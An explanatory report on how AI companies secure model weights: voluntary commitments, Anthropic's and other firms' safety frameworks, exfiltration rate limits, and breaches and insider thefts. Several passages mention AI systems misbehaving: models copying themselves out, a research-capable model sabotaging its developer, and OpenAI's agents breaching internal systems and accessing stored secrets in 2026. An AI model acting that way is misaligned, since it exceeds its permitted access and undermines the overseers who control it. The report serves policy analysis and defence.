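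Other critics thought the wording made the commitments too easy to meet. Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who tracks AI companies' safety work, argued in Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* that most companies technically met most of the commitments, but often weakly. He gave the example of the promise to reward outsiders for reporting flaws (often called a bug bounty), which even a programme that excluded many problems with the models arguably met.

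Even a public programme such as OpenAI's bug bounty is hard to score. Transformer reported that the bounty excluded problems with OpenAI's models, but Wang and colleagues later gave OpenAI a point for including them, citing a page that OpenAI had published in 2023. Insider threat programmes are even harder to judge because companies run them out of public view.

OpenAI's February 2025 progress report, *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks*, mainly concerned the promises made at summits in Bletchley and Seoul. Its sentence on security, however, closely follows the White House text and repeats the phrases "insider threat safeguards" and "proprietary and unreleased model weights". OpenAI also mentioned strict access controls and simulated break-ins by internal and external testers. It did not describe its insider safeguards, so the report offers little new evidence on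 the one security point OpenAI had missed.

In December 2024, the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute at New York University, asked signatories for written statements on each commitment. In their answers, Amazon, Google and Inflection disclosed very different amounts about how they protect model weights.

Schrantz (2025), replying to the Brennan Center on Amazon's behalf, called security a priority across the company. Most of the details concerned customers: private network connections, encryption of their data, and a certificate for managing AI risks. Schrantz did not mention protecting Amazon's own model weights, although the center had asked about each numbered commitment.

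Google responded to the commitments in order. On model weights, it said that it developed, trained and stored its models on its own infrastructure, where it could apply its Secure AI Framework with support from central security teams. It also cited the launch of the Coalition for Secure AI. It did not describe an insider-threat programme or say who could access the weights.

Inflection, the smallest of the three, gave the most specific answer. According to its statement, in the same collection as Schrantz's, it encrypted the weights in storage and in transit. Only authorised staff who had passed additional background checks could handle them, under strict access controls. Inflection also encouraged outside researchers to look for ways to steal data, and its bug bounty emphasised protecting weights.

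Wang and colleagues had given Inflection no points for weight security. They found that its published documents restricted access to data and code, but not specifically to weights. If Inflection had published its January 2025 statement a few weeks earlier, it would probably have earned the points for a secure environment and restricted access. Its score would then have matched those of Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft, and the average for all 16 companies would have risen from 17% to about 21%. Inflection's statement, like those of the other companies, is unverified.

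The Brennan Center's brief *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (February 2025) assessed a separate agreement on AI and elections, so it did not establish whether the companies had protected their model weights. The center concluded that voluntary commitments were no substitute for enforceable rules and outside oversight.

### Whether the promise still matters in 2026

The companies intended the commitments to last until "regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force". The White House described them as a first step towards binding obligations. When eight more companies signed, it called the commitments a "bridge to government action" (*Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies*, 2023).

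Wang and colleagues note that Trump's revocation of Biden's executive order on AI did not undo the companies' commitments. No federal law has replaced the promise to protect model weights. A company could argue that California's SB 53 or the EU's AI Act now covers the same issues, since the commitments do not specify that the regulations replacing them must be federal. But a signatory that neither law covers could not make that argument.

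The companies have not publicly abandoned the commitments as a group. In March 2025 the Midas Project, which monitors AI companies, reported that Anthropic had removed the Biden-era commitments from its website. Anthropic's Jack Clark replied that the company still intended to honour them (People of Color in Tech, *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website*, 2025). In July 2026 Anthropic updated a page on how it is "meeting and working towards" its voluntary commitments. Anthropic organised the page by topic because the frameworks it has joined overlap.

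Breaking the promise carries no specific penalty. The Federal Trade Commission, which acts against companies that deceive consumers, could in theory treat a broken public promise as deceptive. It would have to show that an environment was not "appropriately secure", a term with no agreed definition. Public embarrassment is more likely, but only if someone outside the company learns that its security was poor.

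The US government has since moved on to arrangements that are even harder to inspect than the 2023 commitments, which outsiders could at least read. In August 2026 the White House reviewed a framework for evaluating AI models with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, but would not publish it, according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026). Representative Lori Trahan, a sponsor of one of the bills to regulate frontier AI, wanted AI to be overseen by a civilian agency whose work the public could see and question.

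The promise therefore still has some moral and political weight, but almost no legal force. SB 53 gives legal force only to the promises large developers make in their own safety frameworks.

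## Security standards in the companies' own safety policies

A safety framework turns the general case for security into a rule about how well a model's weights must be protected once the model has a given dangerous capability. Anthropic published the first such framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Other developers followed, but Anthropic has applied and revised its policy in the most detail, and critics have checked the company's conduct against the policy's exact wording.

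### Anthropic's promises of 2023 and 2024

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modelled on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for GovAI, that Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put the required protections in place before a model reached the next level. For ASL-3 models, Anthropic promised to make it unlikely that non-state attackers could steal the weights, and to ensure that states could not steal them without significant expense.

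Version 2.0, of October 2024, replaced the detailed list of measures with a required outcome. Anthropic now had to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". The policy excluded state programmes that specifically target Anthropic, which dropped the earlier promise to make theft expensive for states. Anthropic reasoned that a model at this level should not add much to such a programme's ability to do harm. That is plausible for biological weapons, since a state can hire its own scientists, but it does not address the concern Amodei had raised with the Senate in 2023, that a rival state would steal the model itself.

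The rewrite also narrowed the policy's scope. The essay *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* points out that the 2023 version dealt with "containment", which covered a model copying itself out of the company's systems as well as someone stealing it (though barely at ASL-3). The 2024 version dealt only with security.

Anthropic's public log of the policy's versions (Anthropic, 2026) lists security controls the company planned in October 2024. These included tools that let researchers work with a model without direct access to its weights, fake model weights to bait intruders, and specialist sweeps of offices for listening devices. The company described these plans as non-binding and said many of the measures were already in place.

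### What the ASL-3 standard required in May 2025

Anthropic first applied the ASL-3 Security Standard on 22 May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. Anthropic's policy required the standard for models that could significantly help people with a basic science education to obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 could do this, but could no longer rule it out, so it applied the standard as a precaution.

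| Attackers the standard covered | Attackers it left out |
|---|---|
| Hacktivists, criminal groups and terrorist organisations | State programmes that specifically target Anthropic |
| Corporate espionage teams | About ten non-state groups with state-level resources and new methods of attack |
| Employees with no access to systems that process weights | Employees who have such access or can request it |
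| State programmes using broad, untargeted methods | Insiders working for a state |

The left-hand column resembles the attackers at RAND's SL3, except that SL3 is also meant to stop insiders who have real access.

To meet the standard, Anthropic had to map the likely attacks, put suitable controls in place, plan audits, and document how its models would be protected on other companies' machines. It also expected to need 5–10% of its employees in security or closely related work, and reported 5.2% when it activated the standard.

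The company had added more than 100 security controls and described a few of them. It had automated two-party control for model weights, and it required anyone requesting access to prove their identity with a physical security key.

A second control, called binary allowlisting, stops staff computers from running any program that is not on an approved list. If an engineer opens an attachment containing a password-stealing program, the program does not run because nobody has approved it. An ordinary virus scanner looks for signs that a program is malicious, and may miss a new one. An attacker can still misuse approved software or trick the engineer into typing a password into a fake website, and Anthropic itself presented the measure as a defence against less sophisticated malware.

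Anthropic required cryptographic signatures and, in some cases, extra reviewers for changes to sensitive code. It used Claude to help review routine changes, particularly to less sensitive files, so that the checks would not slow its engineers much.

Outside experts had audited the initial design of the controls and made what Anthropic called important suggestions. Anthropic did not publish the experts' names or findings. The standard required Anthropic to have plans for audits but not to pass one before release, so the public had to rely on Anthropic's own account that the controls worked.

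### How limits on outgoing traffic slow a thief

Anthropic capped how fast data can leave the environments that hold model weights, a control it considered more unusual and experimental than its others. OpenAI had described restricting where its research machines could send data. A cap on speed also slows a thief who has found a permitted destination.

If a model's weights take up one terabyte, copying them at 100 megabits per second, roughly the speed of a good home connection, takes about 22 hours. At 1 megabit per second, it takes about 93 days. A thief can shorten this time by first storing each weight less precisely, which shrinks the file but makes the model somewhat worse.

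| Speed limit | Full file, 1 terabyte | File shrunk to a quarter |
|---|---|---|
| 100 megabits per second | 22 hours | 5.6 hours |
| 10 megabits per second | 9.3 days | 2.3 days |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days | 23 days |

The delay gives defenders time to notice the transfer. If they had a 5% chance of noticing it each day, they would have about a 5% chance of detecting the 22-hour copy and a 99% chance of detecting the 93-day one. The chance would be about 69% for the shrunken file at the lowest speed. Someone must then act on the alarm, which OpenAI's staff failed to do in the summer of 2026.

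Limiting outbound data is difficult for a company that sells access to a model, because the service has to send out a lot of it. Suppose a service produces a million tokens of text per second, at four bytes each. That is 32 megabits per second, so a limit of 1 megabit per second would shut down most of the service. An attacker who could hide stolen data in 1% of that output would need about 289 days to extract a terabyte, but the traffic would look ordinary.

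Anthropic must also move whole models to its cloud providers' data centres, and each transfer needs an exception to the limit on network traffic. The first item on its May 2025 list of unfinished work was reducing exceptions to its controls. Anthropic called the traffic limits preliminary, gave no speeds, and expected to reach limits low enough to make undetected theft very difficult only "over time". Limiting network traffic also does not stop someone from carrying a drive out of the building.

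### The change eight days before activation

On 14 May 2025, eight days before it released Opus 4, Anthropic changed a footnote on insiders in its security standard. The standard had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The new version excluded every insider working for a state and every "sophisticated" insider, a term the footnote defined by access rather than skill. An employee counted as sophisticated if they had continuous access to systems that process model weights, or could request temporary access.

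The revised standard no longer covered people who can request access to the weights, even though two-party control exists largely to restrain them. Anthropic kept that control, so these employees were still supervised, but the company no longer had to show that it was highly protected against them. It called the revision minor and did not say how many employees it affected.

Anthropic gave its reasons in the change log of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). It thought the danger from biological weapons came from large numbers of people using a model without safeguards, and that this was more likely to happen through a jailbreak (a way of phrasing requests that defeats the safeguards) than through theft. The few employees able to steal a model did not change that risk much. The same standard had a second threshold, which covered models that could do the work of a junior AI researcher.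 With these models, Anthropic worried mainly that a model would sabotage the company from inside, which doesn't require anyone to steal it.

The first reason is weak because a single employee could post the weights online and give everyone a model without safeguards, which is the situation Anthropic said it feared. As for the second reason, a stolen model that can do research would help a less careful developer catch up, regardless of how Anthropic's own copy behaves.

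Insiders are also hard to separate from the criminals who remained in scope. Criminal groups often try to take over the accounts of people with access, so a company that cannot stop a dishonest engineer may struggle to stop a hacker using an engineer's login, although a login from an unfamiliar device can reveal the hacker.

The timing raised the suspicion that Anthropic had been unable to meet the earlier standard. But the company may have met it with temporary measures that were too costly to keep, or may have concluded only after 14 May that Opus 4 might need ASL-3 protection. Anthropic has not published anything that settles which explanation is right.

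### Did the standard cover the cloud providers' staff?

That November, Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, argued that Anthropic was probably breaking its policy even as amended. Habryka (2025), in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, reasoned as follows:

1. The standard covers corporate espionage teams, and does not exempt those of Amazon, Google and Microsoft.
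2. "Insiders" are people who work at Anthropic, so the May exclusion does not apply to a cloud provider's staff.
3. Customers can use Claude in many of these companies' cloud regions, so its weights must be in many of their ordinary data centres.
4. A senior executive at a provider could give such a team physical access to the machines and have the access records altered.
5. A competent team with physical access could extract the weights from a running machine without much trouble.

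Habryka thought such a theft unlikely. He put the chance that any of the three companies would consider an attempt worth the risk within a year at about 6%, and he did not find Anthropic's choice especially reckless. He objected because he believed Anthropic lacked the protection it had promised against a class of attacker.

Two Anthropic employees replied. Jason Clinton, by then deputy chief information security officer, wrote that Anthropic applied ASL-3 protections in all its cloud environments and had made no exceptions. He would not discuss particular partners. According to Habryka, Clinton later added by email that the May change addressed the concern.

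Holden Karnofsky, who later led the policy's next rewrite, replied that Habryka's scenario was out of scope. He understood "insider" to include people at partner companies with authorised access, citing a US government definition. He also doubted that executives would approve such a theft, and said his main concern at this level of capability was individual terrorists and small groups.

These replies are hard to reconcile. If the standard covered the providers' staff, Anthropic needed protections that worked against them; otherwise it needed none. Later in the discussion, Karnofsky narrowed his position, saying he had been thinking of people authorised to access the weights. He could not explain why the footnote referred to access to the systems that process the weights. His impression was that Anthropic was highly protected against partner employees who could reach the machines but were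 not authorised to access the weights. He added that the judgement was not his to make and that he did not know all the details.

Habryka's reading fits the text better. The footnote that defines insiders is attached to the words "internal employees" in the list of attackers. The standard covers partners separately, under a heading on third-party environments, and Anthropic reported that partners had to apply equivalent controls, including their own insider threat protections. None of this suggests that a Google executive was an Anthropic insider.

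Habryka's fifth premise is less certain. Another participant pointed to Amazon's Nitro system, a server design that gives Amazon's staff no way to log in to customers' machines, and to a favourable review of it by the security firm NCC Group. Habryka replied that attackers with unlimited physical access have a long record of defeating such hardware. He added that most of the protections recommended in Anthropic's own paper with Pattern Labs on confidential computing were not yet standard in data centres. That is evidence about the industry in general, and Anthropic may have negotiated better protections. An outsider would need to see its contracts and inspect the machines to find out.

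### From requirements to recommendations in 2026

Karnofsky told Habryka he would press for a clarification in the next version. Version 3.0, published on 24 February 2026, instead dropped Anthropic's commitment to pause, though the company kept its ASL-3 protections. Williams and Freund report that the new version moved stronger security, at around RAND's SL4, into industry-wide recommendations that Anthropic does not commit to follow alone.

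Anthropic justified this with the collective-action argument that Google had made a year earlier. It argued that if one careful company stops to build protections while others carry on, the least careful ones determine how fast AI advances. The earlier policy was already conditional, since it set strict requirements but let Anthropic relax them if competitors did less. The new policy starts from weaker requirements, which Anthropic will strengthen if competitors do more or if it has a clear lead.

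Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to view it more favourably, because they preferred an honest statement of limits to promises the company would not keep. They still thought Anthropic could have promised more on its own, such as minimum staffing or investment for its safety goals. Such a commitment would have suited security well, since the old standard already included a staffing figure.

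Version 3.4, in effect since 8 July 2026, leaves a wide gap between what Anthropic promises and what it recommends.

| What the model can do | What Anthropic plans to do itself | What it recommends for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons | Maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections | Stop opportunistic theft |
| Replace the rare experts needed to create new ones | Apply protections at least as strong to more uses of the model | Security roughly at SL4 |
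| Automate or dramatically speed up AI research | Finish ambitious security research projects and monitor all critical development work | Security roughly at SL4, and control of every insider, including the chief executive |

The recommendation on insiders is much stricter than the 2025 standard, which did not cover threats from anyone who could request access. Anthropic evidently considers these people a serious threat once a model can do the jobs of the company's researchers.

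If Anthropic has such a research model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it promises to delay development as needed until it can make a strong argument that the risk is contained. It also promises to delay in this way to match its competitors, if all of them can make that argument. Both commitments depend on Anthropic's assessment of other companies' security, and companies publish little about that.

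Anthropic's risk report needs outside review only if it covers a model that has crossed the research threshold and the public version omits important information. Since April, the trust that elects part of Anthropic's board has also been able to request a review. Reviewers must not have a financial interest in the company and will see almost everything in the report. They review Anthropic's account of its defences but do not test the defences themselves. A separate yearly review checks whether the company followed its own procedures.

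Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy remains voluntary. The company keeps a separate document for its duties under laws such as SB 53, so breaking a promise in the policy does not automatically violate that law.

### Anthropic's dated goals

Anthropic now puts its security plans in a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of dated public goals that it does not treat as firm commitments. Its main security goal in the October 2026 edition was to complete a strong majority of a long list of security improvements by 1 July 2027 (Anthropic, 2026). It had just added the physical security of data centres to the list because it was building its own. It also thought its models could plausibly automate AI research as soon as early 2027. Anthropic could therefore meet its security goal on time but months after building the model that most needs protection.

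The roadmap also covers experimental projects. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), an archive of earlier goals, shows that the candidates in February included a study of using confidential computing throughout a model's development. Anthropic chose two other projects, one of which was a small trial of working under extreme security, including on networks isolated from the outside. In May the company postponed the trial's first phase from 15 May to 30 September so that staff could work on more immediate improvements, and it doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years.

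By October it had built prototype environments and measured how much they slowed its work, and it planned to run some models in isolated environments soon. It had done little on the physical security that was supposed to go with them.

The second project checks that an answer came from a particular set of weights. This protects against someone secretly altering or replacing the model, but does not stop theft. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists the security of model weights among the measures that could block a misaligned model. The concern with containment, which disappeared from the policy in 2024, therefore appears again in another document.

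### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, tied security to a model's risk rating. If a model was rated high risk before safeguards were applied, OpenAI would harden security to prevent the model's exfiltration, for example by limiting access to a named group of people.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets two thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI that improves itself. A model reaches "high" if it could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and "critical" if it could open new ones. At the high level, OpenAI requires security controls, including several layers of defence, restricted access, secure software development and constant monitoring. The framework also calls for regular checks by independent security auditors, but does not require OpenAI to publish the results in full. This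 is a clearer commitment than the plans for audits in Anthropic's standard.

OpenAI did not say what class of attacker these controls must stop, or tie them to a RAND level. An auditor can therefore check whether the controls exist and work as described, but has no specified attacker to assess them against. Anthropic's list of attackers caused an embarrassing dispute, but Habryka needed that list to have anything to test.

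OpenAI's 2025 framework contained no finished security standard for the critical level. Under it, OpenAI would halt development of a model at that level until it had specified one. That rule was stricter than anything in Anthropic's current policy, and it mattered when Astra reached the critical level for hacking in 2026. OpenAI added extra protections before releasing Astra, in the spirit of the rule, but OpenAI itself judged whether they were enough.

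OpenAI also reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed and publicly acknowledge the adjustment. Google's policy doesn't require the company to announce when it uses its exception for matching other companies' security.

### Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and xAI

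The other four large American developers published shorter security promises in 2025. Microsoft's Frontier Governance Framework is the most specific. If a model poses a high risk in weapons, hacking or autonomy, Microsoft promises to protect it against most cybercrime groups and insiders, encrypt its weights, and limit access mainly to core research, safety and security teams. Microsoft reserves its strongest safeguards for models at critical risk but doesn't name the attackers those safeguards should stop.

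Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework requires security measures to prevent unauthorised access to the weights and safeguards of any model that reaches a critical threshold in weapons, hacking or automated AI research. Amazon relies heavily on the existing protections of its cloud business. It has an advantage over Anthropic here because it owns the data centres and does not have to trust another company's staff.

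Meta's Frontier AI Framework limits access to a high-risk model to a core research team and calls for protection against hacking and exfiltration. At critical risk, Meta would stop development and limit access to a few experts, with security as strong as is technically feasible and commercially practicable. The commercial condition allows Meta to weaken the protection of its most dangerous models to save money. If Meta judges the remaining risk moderate, it may publish the weights, which then no longer need protection from theft.

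xAI made the simplest promise. In a February 2025 draft it intended to have security sufficient to stop a motivated attacker who does not work for a state. In the August version it stated that it already had. The promise applies without waiting for a model to reach a danger threshold, which is better for security than a trigger that the company may notice late. But xAI gave little detail that would let anyone check it.

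| Company | Attacker named | What triggers the protection | Outside check of security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Most non-state attackers; not insiders with access to systems that handle weights | Help with chemical or biological weapons | Audits planned under the 2025 standard; review of risk reports in limited cases |
| OpenAI | None | High or critical ability in weapons, hacking or self-improvement | Regular independent audits |
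| Microsoft | Most cybercrime groups and insiders | High or critical risk in weapons, hacking or autonomy | Simulated attacks by outsiders where appropriate |
| Amazon | Malicious actors in general | Critical ability in weapons, hacking or AI research | No specific audit of weight security promised |
| Meta | None | High or critical risk of a catastrophic outcome | No specific audit of weight security promised |
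| xAI | Motivated non-state attackers | None; applies generally | No specific audit of weight security promised |

None of these six companies names a foreign intelligence service as an attacker its own security must stop, although Anthropic and OpenAI had warned Washington about theft by such services. Google comes closest by recommending SL4 for models that fully automate AI research, but that also depends on the rest of the industry. The omission is partly honest, since RAND had judged defence against the most capable states infeasible for now. But RAND did not judge it infeasible to stop states' routine operations, which is what SL4 is meant to do.

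## Breaches, staff warnings and spending

A safety policy describes the protection a company intends to have. Evidence of how well the company actually guards its secrets comes mostly from failures, such as break-ins, employee complaints and criminal trials. This evidence is biased towards bad news because companies seldom announce thefts they prevented, but it doesn't depend only on what they choose to publish.

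### The intrusion at OpenAI in 2023

In early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and stole details about the design of its AI technologies. The public did not learn of the breach until July 2024, from a New York Times article that also ran in The Star as *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024). Two people familiar with the incident told the Times that the hacker took the details from a forum where employees discussed their latest work. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models.

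Executives told the staff about the breach at a company meeting that April. They did not tell the public because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. They also believed the hacker was a private individual with no known ties to a foreign government, so they saw no threat to national security. The company did not inform the FBI or any other law enforcement agency.

If the two sources were right, the hacker got no model weights. That is only weak evidence that OpenAI kept its models well separated from its office systems, because the hacker may never have tried to reach them. The hacker did get know-how, which RAND later judged far harder to contain than weights.

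OpenAI's response is easier to fault. Its executives decided for themselves who the hacker was, though the FBI was probably better placed to check, since a foreign intelligence service can pose as a lone hacker to avoid attention. Two years later OpenAI asked the US government to share classified intelligence about such threats with AI companies. Agencies can give better warnings if companies also report their own break-ins. Even California's SB 53 would probably not have required a report in this case, because the hacker took no model weights and injured nobody.

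### Leopold Aschenbrenner's memo and dismissal

OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on AI safety, in spring 2024. Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board* summarised the account he gave on the Dwarkesh Podcast that June. He said he had written an internal memo calling OpenAI's security "egregiously insufficient" to stop foreign actors from stealing model weights or key algorithmic secrets, and that the few colleagues and leaders who read it mostly told him it was helpful.

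By his account, OpenAI had a major security incident a few weeks later, and he sent the memo to a couple of board members. The board then pressed the company's leaders about security. The leaders were unhappy that he had gone to the board, and the human resources department gave him a formal warning.

OpenAI fired Aschenbrenner several months later, after he had shared a document on safety and security measures with outside researchers. The company told him the document contained sensitive information, reportedly a line about planning for human-level AI by 2027 or 2028. Aschenbrenner replied that he had removed anything sensitive and that OpenAI had published a similar timetable itself. He said the company told him the security memo was the reason he was fired rather than warned again.

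OpenAI denied this. Its spokesperson, Liz Bourgeois, told the Times that the company appreciated the concerns he had raised and that "this did not lead to his separation". She added that OpenAI disagreed with many of his later claims about its work.

The two accounts contradict each other on why Aschenbrenner lost his job, and outsiders have only each side's word. Bourgeois did not dispute that he had written the memo, and she did not address the formal warning in her statement. The dates also don't quite match. The Times linked the memo to the early 2023 intrusion, about a year before the dismissal, but Aschenbrenner described a gap of several months. He may have been speaking loosely or meant a different incident.

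The memo's evidence about weights is the judgement of Aschenbrenner, who worked at OpenAI but was not one of its security engineers. Matt Knight, OpenAI's head of security, told the Times that the company had "started investing in security years before ChatGPT". Both men could be right, because a company can invest in security for years and still be unable to keep out a foreign state. RAND had found in 2024 that frontier developers had not fully carried out even the steps it called urgent, which supports Aschenbrenner's conclusion in general terms.

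His account of the formal warning, if accurate, may matter more than his verdict on security. Directors depend on employees to tell them about weaknesses that managers would prefer to handle quietly, and a reprimand discourages others from speaking up. Transformer reported that current and former OpenAI employees called for stronger whistleblower protections that same week, saying many of them feared retaliation. He could not have sent the memo to the board's Safety and Security Committee, an obvious recipient, because the board created it only after he left.

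### Linwei Ding's theft from Google

Between about May 2022 and April 2023, Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, copied more than two thousand pages of confidential documents from the company's network to his personal Google Cloud account. According to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, the documents described Google's AI chips, a network card, and the software that joins thousands of chips into a supercomputer for training and running large models.

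Ding was secretly working with Chinese technology companies at the time. He discussed becoming chief technology officer of one and founded another. His pitch to investors was that he could copy Google's technology, adapt it and so produce a supercomputer for AI. He downloaded the documents to his own computer in December 2023 and resigned from Google within two weeks.

Prosecutors first charged him in March 2024 with four counts of stealing trade secrets, as Tucker reported in *Former Google engineer charged with stealing AI trade secrets for Chinese firms* (2024). In a second indictment, in February 2025, they charged him with seven counts of theft and seven of economic espionage, which requires an intent to benefit a foreign government. At the trial, his lawyer argued that the documents were not legally trade secrets and that prosecutors were turning Google's employee rules into criminal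 law, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial* (2026). The jury convicted him on all fourteen counts on 29 January 2026.

On 20 August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the seven espionage convictions but upheld the convictions for theft. He found too little evidence that Ding had intended to benefit China's government or known that his conduct would (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). Prosecutors did not accuse Google of anything, and the company has said it cooperated with law enforcement.

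Each count of theft carried up to ten years in prison. The court sentenced Ding to one year minus a day, two years of supervised release and a $2,500 fine, and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution, Miller reported in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026). He is appealing. In October the US State Department imposed sanctions on his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

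The Justice Department's description of the stolen secrets does not include model weights. The documents could help someone build a computer for training AI, but they would not provide a finished model. The documents were also far easier to move than weights. Even at a high estimate of one megabyte per page, two thousand pages take up two gigabytes, or one five-hundredth of a terabyte. Monitoring that would catch someone copying a whole model could easily miss two gigabytes, especially when the copying was spread over eleven months.

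Ding uploaded the files to a service run by Google itself, which exposes a weakness that also matters for model weights. Limits on outgoing traffic work only if the company treats its own public cloud as external. A developer that rents its machines from a cloud provider faces a similar problem with other customers' accounts at that provider.

The August ruling called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. That description helped Ding, but it is worrying for AI companies because a feeble effort got thousands of pages out of one of the world's most experienced security organisations. Ding, who had no proven help from a state, was the kind of insider that SL3 on RAND's scale is meant to stop.

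### OpenAI's tighter internal rules in 2025

In July 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had overhauled its security. The newspaper relied on several people close to the company, whom it did not name. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025) lists the main changes from that report:

- "tenting", under which only employees cleared for a project can see its code and data or discuss it;
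- fingerprint scans and other biometric checks for access to sensitive laboratories;
- internal systems that stay off the internet unless someone approves a connection;
- complete isolation of some systems from outside networks;
- stricter vetting of staff.

The Decoder connected the internet rule specifically to protecting model weights. OpenAI had also hired Dane Stuckey, formerly head of security at Palantir, as its chief information security officer.

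OpenAI already had some of these measures. In June 2024 it wrote that its research machines could not send data to the internet by default, and it used tenting for its o1 model that year. According to OODA Loop's *OpenAI clamps down on security after foreign spying threats*, the work had been under way since 2024 and sped up after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a rival model in January 2025. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distillation.

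Most of the listed measures do nothing to prevent distillation, which requires only access to the public service. OpenAI also added defences against distillation, but the new rules for staff make more sense if the DeepSeek episode made the company worry about rivals in general. OpenAI told the Financial Times that it was not responding to any specific breach and was "investing heavily" in security and privacy, as quoted in City AM's *OpenAI’s security crackdown signals new AI battle*.

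Complaints from inside the company are some of the better evidence that it enforced the rules, because unenforced rules wouldn't have slowed anyone's work. One person told the Financial Times that "you either had everything or nothing", though access later became more selective. The complaints don't show how many people could still copy the weights.

The law limits how AI companies can vet staff. The Times noted in 2024 that federal and California law bar OpenAI from excluding people because of their nationality. Knight said the company needed the best minds and had to work out how to manage the risks. City AM reported concern about xenophobia in an industry where many engineers are of Asian descent. Excluding people by nationality would also be poor security, since a state can recruit or threaten employees of any origin.

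### Later breaches

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights up to December 2025. Jeffrey Ladish, who worked on Anthropic's security team until 2022, said in his February 2024 talk *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* that he expected states had already stolen some. He pointed out that most of the targets in leaked NSA records had never appeared in public reports of hacking. That makes an undetected theft plausible, but it is not evidence that one took place.

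In 2026, OpenAI's own AI agents breached its systems. *OpenAI's Models Were Already Breaking Rules* (International Business Times, 2026) also reported that the agents had accessed hundreds of stored secrets. The breach revealed a weakness in the path to the model weights, not a theft of them.

Anthropic and Meta reported that their models had also hacked real systems during security tests. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls Model Security With Sandboxing, 30-Minute Alerts, and Training Pauses* links those incidents to tests run by Irregular, formerly Pattern Labs. Because the models attacked outside targets, the incidents provide little evidence of how well either developer guards its weights.

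### What is known about spending

Outsiders can learn little about how much developers spend on protecting their weights. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a set of grades for AI companies from a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, leaves the question unanswered because companies rarely disclose such spending. OpenAI has described its investments as "significant" and "heavy" without giving an amount. The person who told the Financial Times that OpenAI was expanding its security staff "aggressively" gave no number either.

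A few partial figures exist.

| Figure | What it leaves unknown |
|---|---|
| A few dozen people on Anthropic's security team, February 2024 | Ladish gave this from outside the company, and did not say how many worked on weights |
| 5.2% of Anthropic's employees in security or closely related work, May 2025 | The budget, and how Anthropic defines related work |
| Up to $100,000 from OpenAI for reporting a security flaw, March 2025 | How much OpenAI has paid in total, and for what |
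| About 20% extra computing for OpenAI's new monitoring of its models, August 2026 | The cost in dollars |

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks, as Forlini reported in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). The changes it made also included monitoring what its models do, which according to SecurityWeek uses about a fifth as much computing as the activity being monitored. This is a considerable expense, but the monitoring is mainly meant to control OpenAI's own models, with protection against thieves as a side benefit.

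The staff figure is probably the most useful of the four, because Anthropic tied it to a target of 5–10%. However, it cannot be read as a share of the budget, because frontier developers spend so much on computing that a team with 5% of the staff may account for much less than 5% of costs.

Ladish said that attackers spend millions of dollars developing ways to exploit previously unknown flaws. Someone who found such a flaw in widely used software could therefore probably sell it for far more than the $100,000 offered by OpenAI's bug bounty. A bounty can attract honest researchers and people with minor discoveries, but it is unlikely to match what a government would pay.

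Outside tests and audits also cost money, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have paid for or arranged some. Without the findings, an outsider cannot tell whether the testers spent a week on one office network or months trying to reach the weights. Job advertisements are no clearer, since a long list of openings may mean that a team is growing or that people keep leaving.

### Grades from outside

Several organisations grade AI companies on safety, but a good grade may have little to do with security. The Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, safety frameworks and governance. The institute's staff gathered public documents up to 3 June and sent each company a survey, which five answered. Seven outside experts then graded the companies from A to F in the areas they knew best. The institute averaged their grades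 in each area, then averaged the areas to get an overall score.

| Company | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | C | C |
| Meta | D | D+ |
| xAI | D | F |

The winter edition used a similar method. Fortune (2025) reported that a panel of academics and governance experts graded eight companies on public material and survey answers, and gave few grades above a C.

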